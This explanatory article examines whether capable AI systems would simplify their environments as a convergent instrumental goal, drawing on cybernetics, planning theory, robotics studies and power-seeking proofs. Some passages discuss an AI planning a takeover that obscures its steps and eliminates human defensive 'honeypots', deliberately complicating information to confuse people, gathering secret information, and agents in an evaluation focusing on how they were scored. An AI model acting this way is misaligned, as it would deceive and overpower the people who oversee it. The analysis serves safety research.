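# Would advanced AI systems simplify their environments to make them controllable?

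## What does it mean for an AI system to simplify its environment?

An AI system simplifies its environment when it changes its surroundings so that they have fewer possible states, or states it can predict more easily, instead of getting better at handling the world as it is. Kaj Sotala (2016) suggested in *Simplifying the environment* that almost any capable AI system would have reason to do this, whatever its goal. The idea matters for AI safety because an AI system's surroundings include people, who are often the hardest part to predict.

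A small-scale example is a robot crossing a cluttered room, which can either go around the clutter or move it. In *MessyNav*, Llontop, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave a wheeled robot an arm and a vision-language model, which is a neural network that takes in images and text together. The model first decides whether to push each obstacle aside, pick it up, or leave it alone because it is fragile or too heavy. The robot reached its goal without an unsafe contact in 10 of 15 real scenes. A robot running ordinary navigation software, which steered around anything taller than 20 centimetres, succeeded in 2. The clearing robot was slower, averaging 45.8 seconds a run against 24.5, but these averages cover only successful runs, and two runs are too few to show how much time clearing adds. Success also depended on judging which objects to move. A version of the robot that planned straight from the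 image, without judging the objects first, succeeded 6 times. Another version used fixed categories, so that a cart counted as movable even with glassware on it, and succeeded 4 times.

A robot also needs a rule for when to clear obstacles. *Navigate or Relocate?* (Zhang, Zhu and Kantaros, 2026) describes a planner that works on a half-explored map and computes two shortest routes to the goal, one treating every box as fixed and the other treating the boxes the robot could reach and move as already gone. The robot starts moving boxes only if the second route gets it somewhere the first does not, either to the goal or into unexplored space through a different opening. If a detour over known ground reaches the goal, the robot takes it, even when clearing would make the trip much shorter. Household machines have begun to do something similar. *An AI-powered robot vacuum that can pick up your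 dirty socks* (Morris, 2025) describes a vacuum cleaner that first cleans around the objects it could lift, then comes back to lift those under 300 grams and clean underneath.

A robot that pushes a cart aside simplifies the task of crossing the room, though the room still contains the same objects. In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, the cognitive scientist Kirsh describes a task as a graph whose nodes are situations that call for a choice and whose links are actions. A creature can change this graph to its advantage by adapting itself, moving somewhere else, or adapting the place where it is. A beaver that passes over a difficult stream for an easier one makes its task easier but leaves both streams as they were, so it has not simplified its environment in the sense used here. Kirsh also points out that a change that helps with one task can hurt with another. For example,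 leaving a nutcracking stone in a handy spot saves a search but may also alert a predator.

### Convergent instrumental goals

An agent here is any system that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) puts no condition on how the system works inside, so it could be a neural network or a theorem prover. The agent's environment is everything outside it that affects its results, including people and other machines. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For the robot above, reaching the far side of the room is the final goal and a clear path is an instrumental one.

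Some instrumental goals help with nearly any final goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so staying on helps it reach that goal, and so does having more energy, space and matter. The paper calls such tendencies "drives" and defines them as ones that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They include a drive to acquire resources and a drive to use them efficiently, and simplification is closely related to the drive for efficiency.

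Most later writers discuss the idea in the form that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He proposed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He was wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, though filing them serves most of the things people want. Bostrom also warned that an agent can recognise that it has a reason to pursue one of these five things and still act in ways that an observer would not have foreseen.

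### Sotala's proposal

Sotala proposed simplification as a candidate for this list. He suggested that an agent has reason to simplify its environment "to make it more predictable in a way that aligns with your goals". The predictability has to serve the agent's goals, because a house that has burned to the ground is fairly predictable but useless to an owner who wants to live in it. His premise is that an environment with more interacting components is harder to predict, so an agent in a simpler one needs less computation. He therefore thought simplification might be a special case of two older goals, cognitive enhancement and resource acquisition.

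Bostrom had already mentioned a fairly extreme example of this saving. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less. Sotala has in mind agents that make their environment less demanding, rather than finding an undemanding one as the larva does.

Most of Sotala's examples come from human life. People construct buildings with a controlled indoor climate. Programmers write layers of abstraction, which hide lower-level details so that a person working on one level has only a few things to think about. People buy insurance to avoid unpredictable swings in their finances, sometimes knowing that they will lose money on average. Sotala also includes the Go-playing program AlphaGo among his examples. He credits Hammond, Converse and Grass with a similar idea from 1995, the stabilisation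 of environments. He makes an exception for contests, where a losing player may gain by complicating the game.

Some of these examples are weaker than others. A reader of the post objected that risk aversion is enough to explain insurance: a given loss hurts more when a person has little left, so even someone who knows the exact odds has reason to pay for steady wealth. Sotala accepted the point. Insurance also changes nothing outside the contract, since the house is about as likely to burn down as before and only the owner's bank balance becomes more predictable. The same reader suspected that the whole proposal is just a general tendency towards efficiency. That may well be right, but the proposal would still have content, because a tendency towards efficiency doesn't determine whether agents change themselves or their surroundings.

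Buildings and software are better examples, though both add things to the world. An office block has far more parts than the field it stands on, and a program with five layers has more code than a program with one. Sotala noted that people often simplify by building extra structure. He also doubted that the idea carries over to a whole world, writing that an AI system trying to take over the world might seek to simplify it, but that it is unclear how. If the system can draw on human research, the world is already fairly well understood. Destroying large parts of it would break the regularities that the research describes and create a situation that nobody has studied.

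### Three meanings of "simple"

Sotala's doubt is reasonable because "simple" can mean that the environment has fewer interacting parts, that it has lower entropy, or that this particular agent can predict it more easily.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose a chair may stand in any of eight places in a room, all equally likely. Three yes-or-no questions will find it, if each one rules out half of the places that remain, so the chair's position has an entropy of three bits. Confine the chair to two of those places and one bit is left. Bolt it to the floor and the entropy is zero. For places that are not equally likely, with probabilities $p_i$, the formula is

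$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a chair stands by the desk half the time, by the window a quarter of the time, and in each of two corners an eighth of the time, its position has an entropy of 1.75 bits.

Surprise is defined for a single event and depends on the agent observing it. It equals $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability that the agent's model assigned to the event that occurred. An event with an assigned probability of 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, one at 1/8 carries three, and one at 1/1,000 carries about ten. The average surprise equals the entropy if the model's probabilities are correct and is higher otherwise.

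A system with many parts can have less entropy than a system with only one. A hundred station clocks synchronized by one signal have no entropy for anyone who knows the time, while a single die has about 2.6 bits per throw.

The gap between entropy and surprise matters more for whether an AI system would simplify a world. Consider a city district where each morning's traffic follows one of eight equally likely patterns, and an agent that knows these odds from years of study. The entropy is three bits, and so is the agent's average surprise. Now suppose the agent demolishes the district, and each morning afterwards the rubble either stays put or slides, with even odds. Most of the working parts are gone, and the entropy has dropped to one bit. But the agent has never studied rubble. If it spreads its probability evenly over 32 outcomes that it cannot rule out, its surprise is five bits whether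 the rubble slides or not. The district is now simpler by number of parts and by entropy, but harder for the agent to predict.

The numbers are invented, and the agent's loss may be temporary. If it keeps observing, it will learn the new odds, and its average surprise will fall towards one bit, well below the original three. So whether demolition helps the agent depends on how long it will have to act there and how serious its mistakes are in the meantime. A real demolition would probably go worse, because fires, floods and displaced people would introduce new processes, and the entropy itself might rise.

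An agent can also make its environment more predictable without removing anything from it. Kirsh distinguishes changes that alter which situations and actions are possible from changes that only reduce the mental work of dealing with them. Labelling cupboard doors is a change of the second kind, because the cups stay where they are but are faster to find. An AI system that could get what it needs by labelling would have less reason to reduce the variety of the world. Whether labelling usually takes less effort is an empirical question that we can't answer from the general argument alone.

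### Four ways to empty a room

Suppose someone returns to the cluttered room and finds it bare. This could have happened in several ways, and we would need different evidence to establish each one.

The robot may have removed the clutter because it predicted that a bare floor would be easier to deal with. Showing that a bare floor helps the robot does not establish that it planned this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes writers on convergence for inferring "many agents would pursue this" from "this would help with many goals". He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. To show that an agent planned a simplification, researchers would need evidence that it gives something up for predictability and leaves the clutter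 alone when unpredictability does not hinder it. Where they can read the plan, they should find the expected benefit in it. Zhang and colleagues' planner passes part of this test, since it explicitly computes a route with the boxes gone. But people programmed it to make that comparison, and the benefit it calculates is access, not predictability.

The evidence from language models is less direct. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a second model to score OLMo-3's answers for signs of convergent reasoning, and treats the scores as a probe of the model's output. Text that sounds like a plan to simplify is some evidence, but it is much weaker than a model giving something up to do it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may predict little, because one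 cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. Simplicity seems to have the same problem. Packing a room's books into one crate in the corner simplifies the room for a robot that has to cross it, but a robot that has to fetch a particular book would do better with the books shelved in alphabetical order.

A robot can also clear the room without any plan, because training selected for that behavior. If its designers score whole runs, and the runs in which it happens to shove things aside early go better later, training will strengthen the shoving, whether or not anything inside the robot represents a tidier room. Similarly, Kirsh describes how evolution has built into some animals a partial strategy for reshaping their surroundings, so a beaver can dam a stream without having reasoned about it. To detect this kind of simplification, researchers would have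 to vary the training. They could train one copy of the robot with a score that reflects the later effects of earlier actions and another with a score that doesn't, then check whether only the first clears the floor.

The bare floor may instead be a by-product. A robot scored by the weight of recycling it collects might take the children's cardboard castle along with the empty boxes. The room would then have less variety, but the robot would work no better as a result. To check this, we can replace the castle with one made of a material that adds nothing to the score, then measure the robot's performance. If performance stays the same, the loss of variety was a by-product. If it falls, the robot was benefiting from the bare floor, and we still need to find out whether planning or training led it to clear the floor.

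Finally, the owner may have tidied up before switching the machine on. Morris reports that the robot vacuum's arm moves very slowly and that owners still do better to pick things up themselves. TechRadar's *Roborock Saros Z70 review*, written after two weeks with the same machine, found that the arm could achieve only a limited amount on its own. People can simplify a room in this way even for a machine that has no arm and no model of the room. The relevant evidence is then who moved the furniture, how much effort or money it took, and whether they would have done it without the machine. This evidence reveals very little about what the machine would do if it could move the furniture itself.

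## Why would a simpler world help an agent?

In a simpler world, an agent could plan with less computation and keep its results steady with fewer observations and fewer kinds of response. But the agent has to do the simplifying, and may destroy things it could have used. Whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends largely on how long the agent will go on using the simplified world.

### The cost of looking ahead

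Suppose an agent plans by listing every possible outcome of its next few moves. If each move can go $b$ ways and the agent looks $d$ moves ahead, it must examine about $b^d$ positions. With 35 options per move and four moves, that is $35^4$, or about 1.5 million. With ten options per move, the agent can look six moves ahead without exceeding that number, since $10^6$ is one million and a seventh move would require ten million.

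For this kind of planner, extra computing power is a poor substitute for a simpler world. To look six moves ahead with 35 options at each move, it would have to examine about 1.8 billion positions, which is 1,225 times its original limit. A tenfold increase in computing power would let it look only about two-thirds of a move further ahead.

An agent can shorten its own list of actions by ignoring the bad ones, which changes nothing outside it, but it can't safely ignore what people, machines or the weather might do. Suppose the 35 options per move consist of five actions, each with seven possible responses from the agent's surroundings. If the agent does something that leaves only two possible responses, the options per move fall to ten. Easier planning is therefore a reason for the agent to restrict its surroundings, including the people in them, and not just to narrow its own attention.

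Good planners don't examine every possible sequence of actions, so the computation they need usually grows more slowly than $b^d$. Planning is also harder when the effects of an action are hard to predict. In *Simplifying the environment*, Sotala gives two reasons why Go is harder than chess: it has more possible moves, and a single stone can affect the game drastically in ways that are hard to know in advance.

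*Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) offers a way to make the point about interaction precise. It describes an environment as a set of states, together with actions that turn one state into another. A chess king's position has a row and a column, each with eight possible values, which makes 64 squares. On an empty board, the king can change its row and column independently. The agent can therefore combine a plan for reaching the right row with a plan for reaching the right column, and consider eight rows and eight columns instead of 64 squares. The saving grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten independent parts with eight states each have about a billion joint states, but an agent that handles the parts separately has to consider only 80 states.

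Coupling eliminates this saving. One of Agre and Horswill's examples amounts to a pair of switches where the only available action flips both at once. Starting with both off, the agent can never turn on just one, which would be easy if it could flip them separately. The agent would gain from separating the switches, even though both would remain.

Some uncertainty also remains no matter how much an agent computes. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to estimate the upper limit on the accuracy of any prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors grow over time, so short-range forecasts can work where long-range ones fail. Suppose farmers need forecasts that are right 80% of the time, and forecasts stay that accurate for only ten days. Spending heavily on monthly forecasts would then not help them. An agent close to such a limit can't get a better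 forecast by planning harder. It can respond to events as they happen, or change the system so that there is less to forecast.

### The limit on control

Responding to events has a limit too. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby derived this limit from a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator tries to make the outcomes vary as little as possible. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always picks the same column, each disturbance produces a different outcome.

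Take a table with nine rows and three columns. To get the same outcome in two different rows, the regulator has to pick a different column each time. It can manage this for three rows at most. In the fourth row it must reuse a column and accept a new outcome. Nine disturbances therefore lead to at least $9/3 = 3$ outcomes, whatever the cells contain. If $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, the limit becomes

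$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up in the phrase "variety can destroy variety". The law follows from how a table can be filled in, so no new device could violate it. Ashby stressed that it does not depend on experiment.

A packing line might deliver cups with their handles pointing in one of eight directions, all equally likely. A one-bit signal from a sensor determines whether a turntable leaves each cup alone or gives it half a turn. The disturbance has three bits and the turntable's response has one, so at least two bits remain, which means at least four handle directions. The turntable can reach that minimum by turning every cup whose handle points in one of four neighbouring directions. If a guide rail is fitted upstream so that the handles arrive pointing only straight ahead or straight back, the same turntable can make every handle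 point straight ahead. The rail cuts the number of possible disturbances from eight to two, so one bit of control is enough to hold the outcome fixed.

Ashby's law counts the responses that a regulator has. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related limit that depends on how much a controller knows:

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

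The left side is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves when it observes the system before acting. The first term on the right is the largest reduction a controller can achieve without observing the system. The last term is the mutual information between the system's state $X$ and the controller's state $C$, which is the number of bits of information the controller has about the system. Each bit of information from observation can therefore remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

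Turning the turntable without using its sensor doesn't reduce uncertainty, because a half turn moves the possible directions around without merging any of them. The sensor supplies one bit, so at least two of the original three bits of uncertainty remain. A turntable that could stop at all eight angles would still leave two bits if its sensor supplied only one. An agent with powerful tools but poor information is therefore in much the same position as the original turntable.

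In a longer follow-up, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd define the blind term as the largest reduction in entropy that any one action could produce from any starting distribution, which may be more than it produces from the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four bins. One action tips bin 2 into bin 1 and leaves the other bins alone. Another tips bins 3 and 4 into bin 1, while moving the contents of bins 1 and 2 into bins 3 and 4. If the controller doesn't know where the ball is, either action removes half a bit of entropy. A controller that learns whether the ball is in the first two bins or the last two has received one bit of information, but it can always choose the action that puts the ball in bin 1, which removes two bits. The bound still holds because the blind term is one bit, not half a bit. The first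 action removes a full bit when the ball is equally likely to be in bin 1 or bin 2 and can't be anywhere else.

Many simplifications are blind actions, which work without information about the current state. Touchette and Lloyd note that a controller doesn't need information if it can use actions that send many states to one. A guide rail that forced every handle to point the same way would make the turntable's sensor unnecessary, and bolting a chair to the floor removes the need to look for it. Ashby gives the example of a tortoise, whose shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing without any information about them. He contrasts it with a fencer without armour, who has to watch an opponent closely enough to meet each attack with the right parry. An agent that knows little about its surroundings is poorly equipped to choose the right response to each threat, so it has more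 reason to look for protection that works against many threats or to reduce the number of possible attacks.

A shell doesn't simplify the environment, though, since the tortoise's enemies stay as varied as before. Ashby allowed for this kind of protection by adding a term to his formula to represent the variety that disappears without any response from the regulator. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* criticizes a popular version of the law that leaves this term out and requires a controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium looking for food can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it copes with a fairly complicated environment. The law therefore doesn't show that a weak agent has to simplify its world.

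An agent also doesn't need a steady world to get steady results. Ashby points out that a person in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can't tell what the weather is like, although it varies as much as ever. His law becomes a reason to simplify only when the regulator's capacity is too small for the disturbances. Ashby's remedies for that case are to accept lower standards, increase the regulator's capacity, or find that the disturbances are less varied than they seemed because some of them always occur together. Sotala's proposal amounts to another remedy, in which the agent imposes such a pattern, as with the guide rail, instead of finding one.

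Low entropy isn't sufficient for control. A burned-down house, for example, is predictable but useless. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as only a prerequisite for control.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes explicit that the bound covers a single act of control, but many processes create new uncertainty all the time. Touchette and Lloyd work through the logistic map, a short equation that behaves chaotically at some settings. Suppose that uncertainty about the system grows by at least $\lambda$ bits per step, whatever the controller does without information about the system's state. The controller then has to take in at least $\lambda$ bits per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. If $\lambda$ is 1, the range of possible positions doubles at each step, and the controller has to find out every time which half of the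 range the system is in. A one-time effort to replace this process with a calmer one, where $\lambda$ is 0.1, would lower the requirement to a tenth of a bit at every later step.

### Conventions that reduce computation

People get much of this benefit by keeping things in order. Agre and Horswill use the word "lifeworld" for an environment described by the customary ways of acting in it, including the conventions its inhabitants maintain. Shoppers don't have to remember where each grocery shop keeps the butter, because they can recognise the dairy section from a distance. A driver who always keeps a working flashlight in the car doesn't have to plan for a breakdown in the dark before each trip.

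Hospitals are an example that takes more work to maintain. Staff keep instruments and rooms sterile instead of monitoring every patient for infection and treating the infections that become severe. Since nobody can see whether a surface is sterile, they rely on conventions about place and packaging, such as treating a tongue depressor as clean if it is in a paper wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin. Keeping up these conventions takes work even when nobody benefits. Agre and Horswill note that the staff would go on washing their hands and disinfecting the bathrooms even if the hospital temporarily had no patients.

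Agre and Horswill describe Toast, a program that works as a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen, to show how little computation an agent can need. In one run it made an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of buttered toast, set the table, and cleaned up afterwards. Toast stored no plan and no model of the kitchen. At each step it picked some food that was already cooking, looked up the next action in a table, and carried it out. If it needed a tool and had no clean one, it cleaned one first. This worked because the kitchen had convenient regularities. An egg for scrambling always goes from unbroken to broken to beaten to cooked, so its current state determines the next action. Eggs are interchangeable, and washing a spoon makes it ready for any use.

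Toast benefited from a kitchen that its programmers had made orderly, and it helped maintain that order by washing up. The kitchen still had ovens, pans, cutting boards, several kinds of food, and customers who placed orders. The saving came from putting things in predictable conditions and didn't require fewer kinds of thing. The dairy section and the flashlight work the same way. If conventions like these can provide most of the computational benefit, the planning argument supports a tendency towards order much more strongly than a tendency towards uniformity.

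Some conventions make an agent's own behaviour more uniform and leave its environment unchanged. Hammond, Converse and Grass, whose categories of stabilisation Sotala reproduces, describe how one of them, a regular conference-goer, flies in as late as he can and leaves as late as he can on the last day. This plan works even if he knows nothing about the programme.

Relying on a regularity can also create a reason to protect it. Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* describes Polly, a robot that gave simple tours of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. To avoid obstacles, Polly had to work out where the floor was clear. A common method matches features between images from two cameras and calculates distances from the differences. This takes a lot of computation, and it worked poorly on the laboratory's carpet, which was too plain to provide features to match. Polly's program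 made use of this plainness. It searched up each column of a single image until it met some texture, which it treated as an obstacle. Polly then turned towards the side where the plain region was tallest. A cheap personal computer could do this in real time.

The shortcut works only where the floor is flat, the carpet has no visible texture, and obstacles have some texture and rest on the floor. Horswill's analysis matches each condition to the computation it saves, so a designer can tell which part of the program would fail if a condition changed. A patterned carpet would break Polly's texture test, though the rest of the method could still work with another way to recognise the floor. Polly could not anticipate a new carpet. A more capable agent might, and it would then have to choose between improving its vision system and trying to keep the old carpet.

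### When simplifying pays for itself

We can put the costs and benefits together in a simple break-even rule, which is only an illustration. Let $C$ be the one-off cost of simplifying, $s$ the saving in each later period, and $v$ the value that the agent loses in each period because of the change, including any upkeep. Simplifying pays after $n$ periods if

$$(s - v)\,n > C$$

Suppose the change takes 100 units of resources to make, then saves the agent 4 units per period and loses it 1. The agent gains 3 units per period, so it is ahead from the 34th period. If the loss were 4 or more units per period, the agent would never recover the initial 100.

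An agent that will act for a thousand periods has a reason to simplify its environment that an agent with ten periods left doesn't have. The extreme case is a myopic learner, a system trained only on the immediate result of each output, which gets no credit for savings that arrive later.

Whether simplifying the world is worthwhile depends on how much the agent cares about later periods, as well as how many there are. Suppose it gives each period 3% less weight than the one before. A gain of 3 per period then adds up to a total that approaches $3/0.03 = 100$ but never exceeds it, so giving up 100 to get it is never worthwhile. The same calculation applies to an agent that doesn't discount the future but has a 3% chance in every period of someone switching it off for good.

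A long horizon also makes other investments more attractive. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares) lists more computing power among the subgoals that Omohundro expected of advanced AI systems, and an agent with plenty of it has less to gain from easier planning. Suppose new computers would cost 60 and save 2 per period, and the agent can choose either them or simplification, but not both. The computers pay for themselves from the 31st period, earlier than simplification does, and simplification is the better choice only from the 41st. If the computers saved more per period, they could remain the better choice indefinitely.

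Falling computing costs weaken the case further if planning is all that the agent saves on. Suppose the saving starts at 4 but halves every ten periods, because the computation it replaces keeps getting cheaper. The savings then total less than 60, however long the agent runs, so they never cover a cost of 100. Cheaper computation helps much less when the agent's problem is a lack of observations or responses. The turntable with a one-bit sensor wouldn't do any better with a faster processor. So for very capable systems, the lasting reason to simplify is probably the limits on control more than the computation that planning requires.

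The rule includes only the agent's own losses. If a change makes the agent lose 1 unit of value per period and people lose 50, the 50 doesn't affect the calculation unless the agent's goal accounts for it or people can penalize the agent. So a simplification could be efficient for an AI system and still be bad overall.

### Testing Sotala's examples

If agents simplify their environments to reduce the effort of planning or control, they should do so less when planning and control are already easy. Several of Sotala's examples don't fit this prediction. Insurance is one, since risk aversion can explain it even when planning and control are easy. Suppose a person has 100, faces an even chance of losing 64, and gets satisfaction equal to the square root of her wealth. Without insurance, her satisfaction will be 10 or 6, an average of 8, which is what a certain wealth of 64 would give her. She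 would therefore pay up to 36 for full cover, although her expected loss is only 32.

If people who don't mind risk also bought insurance, simplification would explain some of those purchases. An agent that cares only about its average wealth would refuse to pay 33 for this cover, unless going without it meant making contingency plans that cost more than 1. Sotala's example doesn't show whether people buy insurance to simplify their planning or because they dislike risk. His example of people's preference for the status quo has a similar problem, because a change from tolerable conditions may be more likely to do harm than good, as the reader who raised the objection about insurance pointed out.

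People heat buildings mostly for comfort, so heated buildings are a weaker example than they seem. If the temperature outside were always exactly ten degrees below zero, it would be perfectly predictable, and people would still want heating. Sotala also tentatively suggests that the stable conditions inside a human body reduce the number of possibilities that evolution has to search through. Even if that is right, natural selection produced the stability without any agent planning it.

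Layers of abstraction in software pass the test more convincingly. Hiding the code inside a ready-made sorting routine gives a programmer less to think about without changing the sorted list she gets. The reader's other objection, that all this is just efficiency, still applies, and the break-even rule supports it. An agent that follows the rule has no preference for simplicity as such and will stop simplifying when something else takes fewer resources. Predicting when it will simplify therefore requires some knowledge of the resources its options take.

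Only the AlphaGo example is about an AI system. Sotala wrote that programs like AlphaGo give up expected points for lower variance by playing moves that make the rest of the game easier to compute. When the same reader asked whether anyone had observed this, Sotala said he had no source he could formally cite. He had seen people offer it as the reason for AlphaGo's narrow wins, and he said earlier Go programs had apparently behaved similarly.

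A program can win narrowly without favouring simpler positions. Suppose one move gives it a 95% chance of winning, usually by a single point, and another gives it a 90% chance of winning, usually by 20 points. A program that maximises its probability of winning will choose the first move, even if that leads to the more complicated position, because the margin isn't part of its objective. A spectator who counts points will think the program is throwing them away.

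Simplification might still play some part. If a program learns to estimate its chance of winning from its own past games, the estimates will reflect its mistakes. Positions where it rarely makes mistakes will get higher estimates, and a program that is ahead may learn to choose moves that lead to them. Training would then favor simplification only because it helps the program win. To test for this, researchers could collect positions where the program is ahead, measure how complicated the game becomes after each of its moves, and repeat the measurement with much more computing time per move. If the program simplifies because it can't search far enough, it should do so less with more computing time. If it gives up points only because the margin of victory doesn't affect its choice of moves, it should keep giving them up whenever they don't affect its chance of winning.

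## When would an agent rather study or complicate its world?

An agent may do better to complicate its world than to simplify it if its rivals would handle the added complexity worse than it would. It may do better to study its world if what it learns could change its decisions. If it can't tell what it will need later, it may do best to keep several options open.

### Making things harder for rivals

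In *Simplifying the environment*, Sotala makes an exception for contests, based on Go. Losing players sometimes complicate a game on purpose, hoping that their opponent will misread it or that they will get lucky.

Suppose a player is 10 points behind, and the rest of the game will shift the score by an amount that follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. She has about a 2% chance of catching up. She can start a messy fight in which she expects to lose another 2 points, but which raises the standard deviation to 12. Her chance of winning is then about 16%. The fight is a good idea even though it loses her points on average, because it makes her more likely to win, and her opponent should avoid it for the same reason.

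Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent that can process more complex information than others can gain by making the information around them more complex, even if it isn't behind them. For example, an organisation with financial expertise can gain an advantage over people without it by making financial structures more complicated. Politicians can hide unpopular provisions in complex legislation. Hibbard expects that an AI system with a richer model of the world than people have could confuse them in the same way. He argues from these human cases and has no experiment showing that an AI system would do this.

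Complication benefits an agent only if its rivals lose more from it than the agent does, measured in whatever they are competing for. The Go player's fight meets this condition when losses are measured in chances of winning, but not when they are measured in points. Outside a pure contest, the condition isn't sufficient, because the agent may receive only part of what its rivals lose. Suppose a complicated contract costs a bank 5 in legal work and costs its customers 20 in mistakes. The bank comes out ahead if it receives half of the customers' losses, which is 10, but would be better off with a simple contract if it receives only a fifth, which is 4.

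An agent can also complicate the world for others while keeping it simple for itself. The commenter on Sotala's post gave encryption as an example. A random 128-bit key leaves an outsider with 128 bits of uncertainty and the key's owner with none. So if the world around an AI system becomes harder for people to understand, it may not be harder for the system.

Sotala doubted that an AI system planning to take over the world would gain much by making the whole world more complex, since it is already complex enough to make such a plan hard to carry out reliably. The system could still obscure particular steps that an opponent might predict and thwart. Sotala also suggested that people could use complexity as a defence by setting up "active honeypots", measures that make the human response to a takeover much harder to model. The AI system might have to eliminate these first, which would warn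 people. This defence fails if the system can quietly study the measures instead.

### Looking before clearing

The value of information is how much better an agent does on average by looking before it decides than by deciding without looking. Suppose a robot can save 60 units of later effort by destroying the boxes in a storeroom, but there is a one-in-ten chance that they hold a part worth 500. Destroying them without looking gains $60 - 0.1 \times 500 = 10$ on average. If the robot looks first, it will destroy the boxes only when they don't hold the part, for an average gain of $0.9 \times 60 = 54$. Looking is therefore worth 44, and the robot should do it if it takes less effort than that.

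If the part were worth only 50, looking would be worth nothing, because the robot would destroy the boxes whatever it found. Information is valuable to an agent only if it could change what the agent does.

An agent that doesn't know what its surroundings are good for has a reason to put off destructive simplification. For example, a robot can inspect the boxes in a room and still clear them out afterwards, but it can't inspect boxes that it has already destroyed. This reason weakens as the agent learns, so it protects the surroundings only for a while.

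Study can also replace simplification. Once a robot has mapped an unfamiliar building, knocking down walls won't make the layout any more predictable. But the robot has to keep checking things that keep changing, so preventing the changes can sometimes take less effort. Suppose one of two bridges closes at random each day. Finding out which one takes a minute, while preventing the closures for good would take 600 minutes of work. Prevention takes less total effort only after day 600, and never does if keeping both bridges open takes a minute or more of upkeep a day.

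Studying the world can harm the people in it. Hibbard expects AI agents to seek better observations to improve their predictions, even when others consider the information secret.

### Curiosity

The storeroom robot looks in the boxes only because the answer is useful. A curiosity-driven agent gets a reward for finding things that its model predicts badly, whether or not they help with anything else. If the reward were the agent's surprise, the agent could earn one bit per toss by watching a fair coin forever. Researchers have therefore designed rewards that favour things the agent can learn. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) reviews several. In one of the earliest, Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, the agent avoids both fully predictable and random situations. Another rewards the agent for improving its predictions.

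Such an agent might not protect a complicated world. Curiosity gives it a reason to preserve what it doesn't yet understand, but in the earlier example of the city district, an agent that already knows the traffic odds has nothing left to learn there, so it earns no reward for improving its predictions. It can earn a reward by demolishing the district and learning how the rubble behaves.

There is some evidence that AI agents will put great effort into studying part of their environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a July 2026 evaluation seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how the test scored them. But this is only one case, and understanding the scoring was also a way to pass the test. The agents may have had no interest in knowledge for its own sake, and they might have simplified part of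 their environment instead if that had helped more. The investigators also had only six days on site and incomplete data, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### Keeping options open

Hedging suits an agent that can neither find out what is coming nor control it. A driver doesn't know where she will get her next puncture, and clearing every road of nails would be too expensive, but a spare wheel will help almost anywhere. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. They call this benefit preparedness.

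Simplification can conflict with preparedness, since an empty storeroom has no spare parts in it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that keeping options open is the best choice for most goals in many environments. Their argument works even for a very small decision tree:

```
start ── left ───── room A
      └─ right ──┬─ room B
                 └─ room C
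```

Suppose a robot can go left to room A or right to one of two other rooms. It will stay forever in the room it enters, and only the reward in that room matters. Its goal assigns rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the rooms in some order, so there are six possible goals. Room A has the highest reward under two of them, so going left is best for two goals and going right is best for the other four.

We can reach the same conclusion without counting. If a goal makes left the best choice, swapping the rewards of rooms A and B gives a different goal that makes right the best choice. Right is therefore best for at least as many goals as left, and the goals that favour room C give it a majority. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Roughly, if one branch contains a copy of all the lasting outcomes in another, plus some more, the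 larger branch is best for most goals. If right led to nine rooms, left would be best for only a tenth of the possible orders.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many goals. Suppose a robot can go left to one room, or go right and choose between two. If each room's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, going left yields 1/2 on average, and going right yields 2/3 because the robot can pick the better room. But the move that gives an agent more power isn't always best for most goals. In one of their examples, moving to a state with a power of 3/4 is best for only a third of goals, and moving to a state with a power of 2/3 is best for the rest. The higher-power state offers an extra outcome, but it is a detour for an agent that wants one of the others.

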